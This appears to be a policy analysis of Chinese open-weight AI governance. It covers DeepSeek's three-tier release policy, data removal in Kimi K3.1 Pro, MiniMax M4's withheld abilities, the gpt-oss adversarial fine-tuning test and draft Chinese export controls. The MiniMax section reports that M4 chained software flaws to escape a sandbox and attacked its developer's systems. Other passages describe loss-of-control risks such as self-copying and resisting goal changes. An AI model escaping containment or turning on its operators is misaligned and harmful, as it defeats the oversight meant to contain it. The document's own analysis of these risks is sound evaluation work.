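The signatories committed to setting up safety teams, testing models before release, protecting data, securing their infrastructure, telling the public about a model's limits and risks, and doing safety research. Commentators have described these commitments as closely mirroring Seoul's, and the subjects do overlap, but the Alliance text has no equivalent of Seoul's central promise. Companies are asked to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but the text does not specify what happens if a model exceeds one or set a deadline for publishing a framework. Its list of fields in which large models need testing covers industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, but omits weapons and hacking.

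The two texts also treat open release differently. The Alliance commitments include a pledge to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", but give no example of such a measure. The Seoul commitments never mention publishing weights, and refer to weights only in two passages about protecting unreleased ones from theft. Seoul is still the stricter text for an open-weight developer, because signatories have to consider foreseeable misuse and how well their precautions work, and publishing a model is the widest possible way of deploying it. Someone will foreseeably train the refusals out of a downloaded model, so a company that took the Seoul promise literally could not count those refusals as much protection.

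Breaches of the Alliance commitments are hard for outsiders to detect. Alibaba and Z.ai promised to test models before release, but not to publish the results. The absence of published safety evaluations for Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 therefore does not prove a breach, although it fits badly with the companies' promise to be open about risks.

The best evidence on how signatories have performed comes from CAICT itself, which in November 2025 published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, all three of which are signatories. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI, reports that CAICT rated nine of the models medium risk and two high risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Because the models were already public, the results could inform only later releases.

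In July 2025, CAICT presented an expanded version, reproduced in Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It keeps the sentence on open source and adds promises to cooperate internationally and prevent the abuse of AI in high-risk settings. It drops a phrase from 2024 about studying "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* criticizes DeepSeek for being absent from this second round. That criticism is weak because the published text names no company signatories, and CAICT described its next step as helping the existing signatories carry out their promises.

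The expanded version came out under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association's main job was to represent China abroad. The association does not test models itself, though several of its member institutions do.

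### Beijing's positions

Chinese officials first discussed the risks of open-weight models in detail in September 2025, in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, issued it as non-binding guidance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these risks. The framework's drafters worried that a flaw in a popular base model could spread to everything other developers build on it, and that open models could make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'".

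The framework's only remedy for such flaws in open models is for developers to assess more carefully how the flaws spread. To prevent loss of control, it suggests "circuit breakers" and one-click shutdown, which a developer cannot apply to a copy on someone else's machine. To prevent weapons misuse, it recommends leaving sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data. This precaution still helps after a model is released, because users cannot extract information the model never learned, though a determined user could try to teach it. Moonshot later did much the same with hacking material for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

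The guidance may not remain voluntary for long. Four months after the first version of the framework, the standards body behind it had drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to implement it, and some of those on labeling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, the body invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer take this as a sign that the framework's main audience is domestic. They also judge that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk, in both words and actions.

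On November 27, 2025, China's State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the white paper calls the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent" and mentions China's workshop with the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its passage on military AI also calls for reducing proliferation risks. According to the newsletter, this appears to be the first central government policy document to point specifically to the link between AI and dual-use chemicals. The sections on nuclear, biological and cyber matters do not mention risks from AI. The focus on chemicals may reflect a wish to publicize the workshop more than a judgment that chemical risks are the most serious, since Chinese agencies have raised biological and nuclear risks elsewhere.

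President Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). In the same speech, he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to prevent malicious use and keep AI "always under human control". He did not explain how a government would keep a model under control after its developer had published it.

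Specialists interpreted the speech differently in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short commentaries from a Stanford University project. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that the speech contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular, but doubted that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China concluded that Beijing was not ready to give up open source, and expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Her prediction of stricter rules already had some support. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) points out that, nine days before the speech, Reuters had revealed talks between the Commerce Ministry and leading companies about curbing foreign access to their best models, and draft export controls followed.

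### The new organization and the talks with Washington

The day before Xi spoke, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered there. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University (2026) reported that at least seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on July 31.

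Chinese accounts describe the organization's aims in general terms, such as cooperation, fairness and respect for the UN Charter, and do not mention conditions for publishing a model. Schaefer sees it as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and wants to see broader membership before concluding that it is gaining influence. Most of the known members have no leading AI company and benefit from free Chinese models, so they have little reason to press Beijing for limits on open release. If the organization ever takes a position, it will more likely defend access to open models.

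The United States is the more important counterpart for any limit on open weights, but its official talks with Beijing have moved slowly. In August 2024, US National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed to hold a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time", according to AI Safety in China. After a summit in Beijing in 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a further dialogue. American media reported that the summit agenda included the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, but neither government confirmed this. In July, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, wrote in the DigiChina collection that the dialogue was "still taking shape".

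### The dispute over fairness

Chinese officials and state media accept that AI can be dangerous, but they object to how Americans use that danger. In the same Shanghai speech, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Renmin University of China (2026) carried an article accusing Western media of smearing Chinese AI, citing *The Economist*'s description of China's open-source models as a "trap". The state newspaper *Global Times* made the argument most fully in a December 2026 article, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026). It quoted experts who accused Americans of using a "security" narrative to justify technological blockades and protect their own lead. The article presented stricter release rules at Chinese companies, including a new risk policy from DeepSeek, as evidence of China's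 good faith.

Western critics respond that promises mean little without published tests. AI Frontiers observed in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its Seoul pledge. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek an F for risk assessment. The institute acknowledges that Chinese rules require companies to remove illegal content and report misuse to the authorities, but its reviewers described leaving extreme risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity". The criticism was not purely Western, since the panel included Yi Zeng, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety.

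The same report weakens the critics' position, however. Mistral got the lowest overall score, below DeepSeek, and xAI also failed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models neared dangerous thresholds, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) summarized the findings by saying that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. A Chinese company can fairly ask why it should keep a stricter promise than Anthropic does. But the institute could tell that the Western pledges had been weakened because those companies had published frameworks that outsiders could read and compare over time. Outsiders have no such way to detect a similar retreat by Z.ai.

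American policy also gives the Chinese complaint some support. In March 2025, Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers with listed organizations. The academy is part of the Chinese network meant to talk to foreign safety institutes. The listing does not forbid such talks, but according to AI Frontiers it is likely to discourage them.

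CAICT found that most of the Chinese coding models it tested lacked adequate protection against misuse, and the Cyberspace Administration's framework warns about criminals retraining open models. The risks are therefore real, even if Americans may exaggerate them to hold back a competitor.

### A joint norm on open weights

In The Wire China, Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, propose that the United States and China begin their cooperation with open-weight models. They suggest a joint technical working group, which could later draft shared standards for high-risk open models and agree on "red lines" for dangerous abilities. They argue that both governments want open models to flourish and that a serious incident would produce a public backlash in both countries. Open models also cross borders easily, so a model released in one country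 could harm the other.

Loke and Casper's most distinctive argument is that an agreement on open-weight models would require less trust than arms control, because anyone can download a model and test it. Arms control agreements often fail because neither side will let the other inspect its weapons. This is true, but testing a model after its release is too late to prevent harm, since everyone else has it by then too. The tests could show that a company had broken an agreement, which would put pressure on its next release. To stop a dangerous release, the two sides would have to test the model while it was still private, and that requires some of the trust that Loke and Casper hope to avoid.

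British and American government testers examined Kimi K3's hacking ability before Moonshot published the weights, which suggests a way around part of this problem. A modest joint norm could require developers to offer a powerful model as a hosted service for a fixed period before publishing it, and to tell both governments about serious findings. Such tests would be a weaker guide to what people could do after fine-tuning the model, and the developer would have to be willing to act on a bad result.

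A ban on publishing models above some threshold looks much less likely. Leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed already, so a ban would mainly affect Chinese ones. Loke and Casper acknowledge that Beijing values open models partly because they weaken the effect of American chip controls. Beijing would presumably want something in return for giving them up. Washington is also poorly placed to ask for a ban, since its own review framework exempts open models, according to press reports.

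The two governments' recent documents also emphasize different dangers. The American order of June 2026 sets its threshold by hacking ability alone, while the Chinese white paper singles out chemicals. Chemical weapons may be the easier place to begin, because both countries have joined the treaty banning them and Beijing's own guidance already recommends removing the relevant training data. Hacking is harder to handle this way because the skills a model uses to attack software also help it find and repair flaws, and both countries want their companies to have those skills.

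## Company rules for deciding whether to publish weights

Governments have not agreed on any limit for open-weight models, so each company decides for itself what to publish. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek released a 12-page summary of the rules it will use. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), observers have described the rules as China's first risk policy for advanced AI written specifically for open weights. That fall, Moonshot AI and MiniMax instead changed their models before releasing them.

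### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek's starting position is that it will keep publishing weights. It argues that open weights speed up research, let outsiders examine how a model behaves, allow users to keep data on their own machines, and reduce dependence on any single service (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*). It says it aims to manage the risks of publication while keeping these benefits, without treating openness itself as a risk (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*).

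The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale. DeepSeek defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. The category includes models that copy or improve themselves, seek power, or resist changes to their goals.

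DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. Approval for the website and API therefore does not carry over to the download. In each risk area, the company's testers answer three questions in order:

1. What is the model able to do?
2. Does it tend to do it?
3. Can the precautions available in this channel reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level?

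The second question separates a model that could deceive its users from one that tends to. 刘 (2026) highlights this distinction in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The question is more informative for a hosted model than for a published one, because users can retrain a published model to change its tendencies.

The answer to the third question depends on the channel, because DeepSeek's filters run only on its servers. If the company plans to publish a model, it turns those filters off and tests the model again in all four areas. 程 lists this test among the conditions for the middle tier, but 赵 and 刘 both say it applies to every model DeepSeek plans to publish.

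DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers in each area. It compares the model with both the strongest models anyone can download and the leading closed models available through an API.

| Tier | Model's standing in one risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, precautions, a test without server-side safeguards, and committee approval |
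| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | No release unless a red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin; committee approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. In a red-line analysis, the company estimates how much risk would remain after its precautions and how far that is from the line. DeepSeek itself judges how much margin is enough. It takes the types of red line from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which ChinaTechNews attributes to Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute.

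For an L2 model, DeepSeek must prioritize precautions that still work after release, which favors changes to the model itself over filters. It must also consider releasing the model in stages. For each type of harm, DeepSeek's risk estimate records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, the risk the release would add by itself, and the release's contribution to the cumulative risk.

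An internal ethics committee must approve any L2 or L3 model before publication. Its members, at least seven including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it sees a need. If the committee finds the remaining risk unacceptable, the release does not go ahead. The company can then postpone it, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

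DeepSeek also promises to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with every general-purpose release. In the card, the company must confirm that it assessed the model under the policy and name the risk areas it covered. It must also summarize the results, including any from outside testers, and give its reasons for releasing the model.

### An invented model in the three tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers but otherwise unremarkable. The scores below are invented, and 100 is the most dangerous.

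| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Closed frontier | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 82 | 70 | 80 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 55 | 62 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 58 | 66 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 48 | 60 | L1 |

The new model averages about 57 across the four areas, and the strongest open-weight models average 59.5. If DeepSeek graded models by overall ability, it would treat the new model as L1 and could publish it after an ordinary assessment. Because DeepSeek grades each area separately, it notices that the model has caught up with the strongest closed models in hacking.

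Publishing the weights would release the model's chemistry and hacking abilities together, so the L3 grade for hacking applies to the whole release. DeepSeek could still offer the model through its website and API if its filters and account checks reduced the hacking risk enough. To publish the weights, its staff would have to test the model without those filters, write down why the remaining risk was safely below the red line, and persuade the committee.

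If the developers could not show a safety margin, they could try to weaken the model. Suppose retraining it without hacking material lowered its cyber score from 82 to 74. The model would move to L2, because its score would be below the strongest closed model's 80 but above the strongest open-weight model's 70. It would still need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, but L3's default ban would no longer apply.

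DeepSeek could also wait without changing the model. If an American company launched a closed model that scored 88 in hacking, the original model's score of 82 would put it in L2. If another Chinese company then published the weights of a model that scored 85, the original model would move to L1. DeepSeek could then publish it after an ordinary assessment, even though its hacking ability would be the same as when it was in L3.

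### How the tiers move

The tiers measure marginal risk rather than risk relative to a fixed baseline. This is a reasonable way to judge a single release, and American officials used similar reasoning in the AI Diffusion Rule.

As with gpt-oss, the problem comes from repeating the comparison. Each time a company publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's L1 ceiling rises, and DeepSeek can then publish anything below it with only an ordinary assessment. The least cautious publisher therefore has the most influence over DeepSeek's lowest tier. A careful company also has a reason to let others go first, since the first to publish at a new level faces a harder review that later publishers may avoid.

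Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how quickly this could happen. It scored 81% on a hacking test on which its predecessor scored 33%. Suppose that in October 2026 DeepSeek had a model that would score 75% on the same test, and no other open-weight model had scored above 33%. DeepSeek would have had to put its model in L2 or above. After Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, the same model would have been L1.

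Restraint can spread from one company to another in the same way. Moonshot removed hacking material, which cut K3.1 Pro's score from 90.5% to 81%. If Moonshot had published the stronger version, DeepSeek's L1 ceiling on this test would have been 9.5 points higher.

Western companies have a similar influence over L3. When Anthropic or OpenAI offers a more capable model through an API, the closed frontier rises, and a Chinese model that matched the old frontier may drop to L2. A model withheld from general sale may not have this effect, because ChinaTechNews describes the closed reference group as models accessible by API. When Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected partners, it gave DeepSeek no reason to raise the threshold for cyberattack capabilities. If Anthropic later sold general access to a model with the same abilities, the Chinese rule would loosen even though the weights stayed in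 America.

The tiers also become harder to apply as open models approach closed ones. L2 covers only the capability gap between the two, so it shrinks as that gap narrows. If an open-weight model overtook the closed frontier in some area, L2 would disappear there, and a new model with capabilities between the two would meet the definitions of both L1 and L3. A cautious company would apply the stricter tier, but none of the published descriptions of the policy covers this case.

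Comparing models by ability also leaves out who can afford to use them. Kimi K3 needs a server that rents for about $1,300 a day. A slightly weaker model that ran on one inexpensive chip would be rated L1 relative to Kimi K3, but publishing its weights would add real risk because many more people could run it privately. Publishing a model that a criminal group could retrain more cheaply would also add real risk.

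DeepSeek's written estimate of marginal and cumulative risk could reveal some of these problems. The policy also has a general rule, which presumably covers L1 models, that DeepSeek will not proceed if the remaining risk is unacceptable. But high cumulative risk does not automatically move a model into a higher tier, so a series of small L1 releases would stop only if someone at the company judged their combined risk unacceptable.

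### How the tiers would apply to DeepSeek V4 Pro

A week before it published the policy, DeepSeek received an outside assessment of an updated version of V4 Pro. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested the model with and without extra safeguards and compared it with its April predecessor, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In every area tested, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of both the best open-weight and the best closed models.

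On that evidence, V4 Pro would be L1 in all four of DeepSeek's areas, and the new rules would add little to the existing obstacles to releasing it. The assessment doesn't show how strictly DeepSeek would treat a model in L2 or L3.

The result may depend on how DeepSeek defines the tiers. 程 describes a comparison of risk, whereas 刘 and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describe a comparison of capability. V4 Pro was worse at covert manipulation than its predecessor, but it was clearly more willing than other models to attempt persuasion on harmful topics. It is L1 for manipulation by capability, but DeepSeek might have to put it in a higher tier if willingness also counted. Concordia AI warns that lower capability does not necessarily mean lower risk in use, especially for a model that people can run without outside safeguards.

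DeepSeek paid for the assessment, but Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The two agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings. These are good terms for a commissioned study, but Concordia AI also co-wrote the framework from which DeepSeek took its red-line categories. DeepSeek therefore relies on one small organization for both part of its standard and the outside test of its model. A second evaluator with different methods would be a useful check.

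### What DeepSeek leaves to its own judgment

DeepSeek has not set numerical limits, so a reader of the summary cannot tell how much help with a pathogen would cross a red line, or how wide a safety margin an L3 model needs. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgment instead. Numerical limits can give a false sense of precision when the tests are poor, and a company can train a model to do well on a known test. But without any number, DeepSeek could change the margin from one release to the next without outsiders being able to tell.

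DeepSeek has also not promised to publish its full safety-margin analysis for L3 models. An internal record can help the committee decide carefully and could help investigators after an accident, but foreign governments and security researchers would have only the summary in the model card. DeepSeek publishes that card with the weights, so an outside expert who found a mistake in the reasoning would find it too late to prevent the download. If the company decided not to release a model, it might never publish a card for it, so its most cautious decisions would be the hardest to verify.

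Under the policy, nobody outside DeepSeek can overrule the committee, whose members include people from the teams that build and sell the models. DeepSeek requires its testing teams to be independent of the teams that manage releases, which reduces this conflict of interest, but both work for the same company. 刘 doubts that companies will reliably keep safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. Only a state license or another legal requirement would give an outsider the power to stop a release.

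DeepSeek's remaining precautions are weaker for published models. It promises license and acceptable-use terms that cover the dangers it has identified, but it releases its weights mainly under the MIT license, which sets no such limits. DeepSeek would have to change the license or add conditions to bind people who only download the weights. After release, it will follow news and research about the model and accept reports of problems, but it can use what it learns to improve only later models.

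The policy is more useful for models that stay private. DeepSeek says it will protect its systems against theft and unauthorized release of the weights. That promise becomes more important once the company withholds models, because a stolen L3 model would have the same effect as a published one, without the review.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to make it less dangerous. DeepSeek prefers this kind of precaution for L2 models because it remains in effect after release.

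The removal had a modest effect. Constantin reported in October that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot thus gave up about a sixth of a possible 57.5-point gain. The model's failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter in an attack that has to succeed at many steps in a row, though a patient attacker can often try again.

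So much ability probably remained because hacking relies largely on ordinary programming skill. A model that understands how programs manage memory and check passwords has much of what it needs to find flaws in them, even if it has never read a guide to attacking computers. Moonshot could not remove all of that knowledge without making the model worse at the coding work its customers pay for. Removing data may work better for chemical and biological weapons, where an attacker depends more on specific facts and procedures that ordinary users rarely need.

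The single test score does not show how easily someone could restore the missing skills. Attack code and descriptions of software flaws are easy to find online, and a user with enough hardware could train the model on them. To measure the protection properly, Moonshot would have to try this itself and report how much data and computing it took to bring the score back to 90%.

After reducing a dangerous ability, Moonshot published the model without stating a score above which it would have kept the weights private. Under DeepSeek's rules, a model that had improved so much at hacking would probably have needed a red-line analysis and committee approval, even after the data removal.

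### MiniMax's restricted abilities

MiniMax found more serious abilities in M4, according to Ma. The model broke modern, peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes that had no publicly known breaks. It found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used kinds of open-source software. It also combined several flaws to escape a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and gain greater control of an outside machine. It attacked MiniMax's own systems, and the company strengthened its defenses in response.

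These abilities emerged from benchmark tests and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. MiniMax trained specialist models in 28 fields and later merged them, and it used a fifth as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for the first stage of training. A company that trains a model this way cannot prevent dangerous skills just by filtering its training text, because the model can also acquire them through practice.

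MiniMax limited some abilities in the general version of M4 and plans to offer them separately to a small number of approved research institutions in China. M4's weights are also on hold, which makes its release the closest Chinese parallel so far to Anthropic's handling of Mythos.

MiniMax's access policy differs from Anthropic's in two important ways. First, MiniMax restricts access to Chinese institutions, although M4 found flaws in software used worldwide. Foreign defenders would have to depend on a Chinese laboratory to report those flaws to the software's maintainers. Second, Anthropic chose its partners to give defenders time to act, whereas research institutions may use M4's restricted abilities for many other purposes.

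MiniMax also still plans to publish a version of M4, so its precautions have to work in a file that anyone can alter. Ma does not report how the company restricted the abilities. Server-side filters or trained refusals would do little to protect the download. If MiniMax made a separate version without those abilities, the public file would be safer, but the company would have to protect the unrestricted version from theft. The safety evaluations should therefore test the exact file that MiniMax intends to publish and include attempts to restore the removed abilities.

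### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, the two areas that worried its researchers most. For biology, they used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they used exercises in which a model breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the altered copies with open and closed models.

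The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed frontier model at the time. The gap was 1.2 percentage points on the test of practical laboratory knowledge. Zhang adds that the best models on this test, both open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of a human expert's score.

DeepSeek's rules would probably have put gpt-oss in L2 for biology, just below the closed frontier. A 1.2-point gap is too small to separate two tiers with confidence. If a model answers 80% of 400 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about two points. DeepSeek would need to either treat a model so close to a boundary as having crossed it or run enough tests to be sure that it had not.

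The studies differ more in what they tested. When DeepSeek turns off its server-side safeguards, the model still has its trained refusals, which may hide dangerous abilities. Concordia AI's test had the same limitation, because its staff used V4 Pro through an API and could not retrain it. No published account of DeepSeek's policy mentions a test like OpenAI's, which used copies of the model retrained to be dangerous.

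This test is the most useful thing DeepSeek could add, and it would not require promising to publish fewer models. It would need computing power, experts in weapons and hacking, and secure storage for the dangerous copies. A large developer already has most of these. The test would set only a lower limit on the danger, since someone else might find a better training method after the release.

### Which Western norms the Chinese rules include

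DeepSeek has adopted much of the usual form of a Western frontier safety policy. It names specific dangers, tests for them before release, and requires stronger precautions as a model becomes more capable. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but it has now published the kind of document that Z.ai and others promised there. Its four risk areas closely match those in the European Union's code of practice, which lists hacking, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. DeepSeek leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, which nearly all Western policies include.

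DeepSeek's policy goes further than many Western ones in treating the publication of weights as a separate decision with its own tests. A company that never publishes its best model has little need for such a rule. If DeepSeek fills in its model cards as promised, it will also tell the public more about its safety assessments than Meta did when it released Llama 4.

DeepSeek's policy lacks the fixed thresholds that are supposed to be central to Western policies. On paper, an American company that limits how much its models can help with biological weapons should keep to that limit whatever its competitors have released. DeepSeek's tiers change with what competitors release, so only its red lines could provide a fixed limit. The difference has narrowed as Western companies have made their own promises depend on what competitors do.

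DeepSeek's policy says when the company will stop a release, but the published accounts do not mention any point at which it would stop training a model. The Seoul commitments cover development too. 刘 reports that in November 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. A pause in training protects against theft and against accidents inside the company, which a decision about publication cannot do.

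## China's export controls on AI models

DeepSeek's ethics committee can stop a release, but nobody outside the company can block one that the committee approves. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed treating the publication of the largest Chinese models' weights as an export that needs a license. In the same proposal, it promised to grant those licenses almost automatically.

### A draft list and a registration duty

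On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48. It contains a draft revision of a list of controlled technologies, which has no legal effect until the ministries adopt it. It also requires certain exports to be registered, starting that day. The draft and the registration requirement are easy to confuse because both refer to the same 40 technologies.

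China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export has two parts. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies may not export technologies in the prohibited part under any circumstances, while the government reviews exports of technologies in the much longer restricted part. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide for AI companies expanding abroad, explains that restricted technologies need an export license. Separate rules under China's Export Control Law cover dual-use goods and technologies, so an AI company may have to comply with both sets of rules.

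The draft would add 23 technologies in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. Of these 40, the ministries would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of 26, according to a MOFCOM spokesperson's answers to the press, reproduced in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The solar entries suggest that the draft is partly meant to protect industries in which China leads. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, gave that reason in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), saying such updates help keep foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technology.

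The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Under the announcement (商务部, 2026), a company must register before it sells a listed technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad, or lets ownership or control of it pass to a foreigner. MOFCOM can add other cases. Exports that had begun but not finished by October 16 are also covered. The company decides whether its own technology is on the list. When it registers, it reports the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price.

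This form suits a sale between two companies, but a model posted for download has no particular recipient or destination, and usually no price. MiniMax nevertheless told the Hong Kong stock exchange on October 23 that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an item-by-item account of the draft. At least one company therefore treats publishing weights as an export it has to register.

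### Which models the draft would restrict

Under the draft's annex, as Token Runner describes it, a large model is restricted if it meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters; or
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The computing threshold of 10^26 operations is the same as in the repealed American rule on closed weights, but it alone would probably cover few Chinese models. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Kimi K3 has about 104 billion active parameters, so a similar model would reach the threshold only after about 160 trillion tokens. Extra training in which the model practices tasks would somewhat reduce the number of tokens needed.

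The parameter threshold is easier to cross. DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 were below it. Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax M4 are above it, and 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* puts Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion parameters. These comparisons assume that officials count all of a model's parameters, as developers normally do when they state its size. If officials counted only the active ones, even K3 would be far below the threshold.

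A developer could avoid the parameter test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but the ranking test might still apply to it. Shen (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, ranked among the top three models worldwide on leading benchmarks. Unlike the draft's other two tests, which are fixed, the ranking test also depends on other companies' progress. If American companies launched ten stronger models, the best Chinese model would drop out of the top ten without having changed. DeepSeek's internal tiers move for a similar reason.

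When companies register, they must apply the ranking test themselves, choosing among evaluations that often disagree. A model may rank fifth at programming and twentieth at answering general questions, so two careful companies could reach different answers about similar models.

None of the three tests measures danger. A modest model that was unusually helpful with pathogens would avoid restriction, while a huge model would be restricted even if its developer had removed every dangerous skill. Size and rank are easier for officials to check and are reasonable signs of general ability, but DeepSeek's own policy is more precise because it grades each risk area separately.

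According to Token Runner, the draft would also restrict AI agents that can break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools. It would also cover chip design at 14 nanometers or below and the technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

### How each route abroad is treated

MOFCOM would treat the export of a model very differently depending on how its developer provides it to foreigners. Its spokesperson said the main question was whether restricted technology leaves China. When a foreign customer uses a model through an API, the weights stay where they are, so the ministry does not count this as exporting the model.

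| Route abroad for a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sharing weights that are already public | Outside the rules |
| Publishing new weights | License needed, granted almost automatically |
| API, website, app or online software service | Not covered |
| Lightweight version on a user's own device | Not covered |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | License needed, but it can be automatic |
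| Installation on other servers abroad | Ordinary license needed |

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) promises to license new open-source releases automatically, which would "basically" let companies export them as soon as they declare, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The same would apply to Chinese companies that run their own computing centers abroad and to joint research that uses foreign resources. MOFCOM also promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai, which would give other countries a practical reason to join.

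Exempting online services from export controls makes sense as a precaution against misuse, because developers keep control of their models, and it also protects Chinese companies' foreign income. The US government took the opposite approach in its June 2026 order to Anthropic.

The treatment of downloads is harder to explain as nonproliferation. A Chinese company would need an ordinary license to install a restricted model on one foreign bank's servers, and officials could examine the bank, but it would get a license almost at once to give the same file to everyone in the world. The rule makes more sense as economic policy, since a private transfer might give one foreign company an advantage, while a public release wins users for Chinese technology everywhere.

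### A model with 2.8 trillion parameters

If the draft takes effect unchanged, a Chinese company's new model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the same size as Kimi K3, would be restricted because of its size, whatever its ranking or training cost. Its developer could still launch it worldwide through a website and API immediately, without a license.

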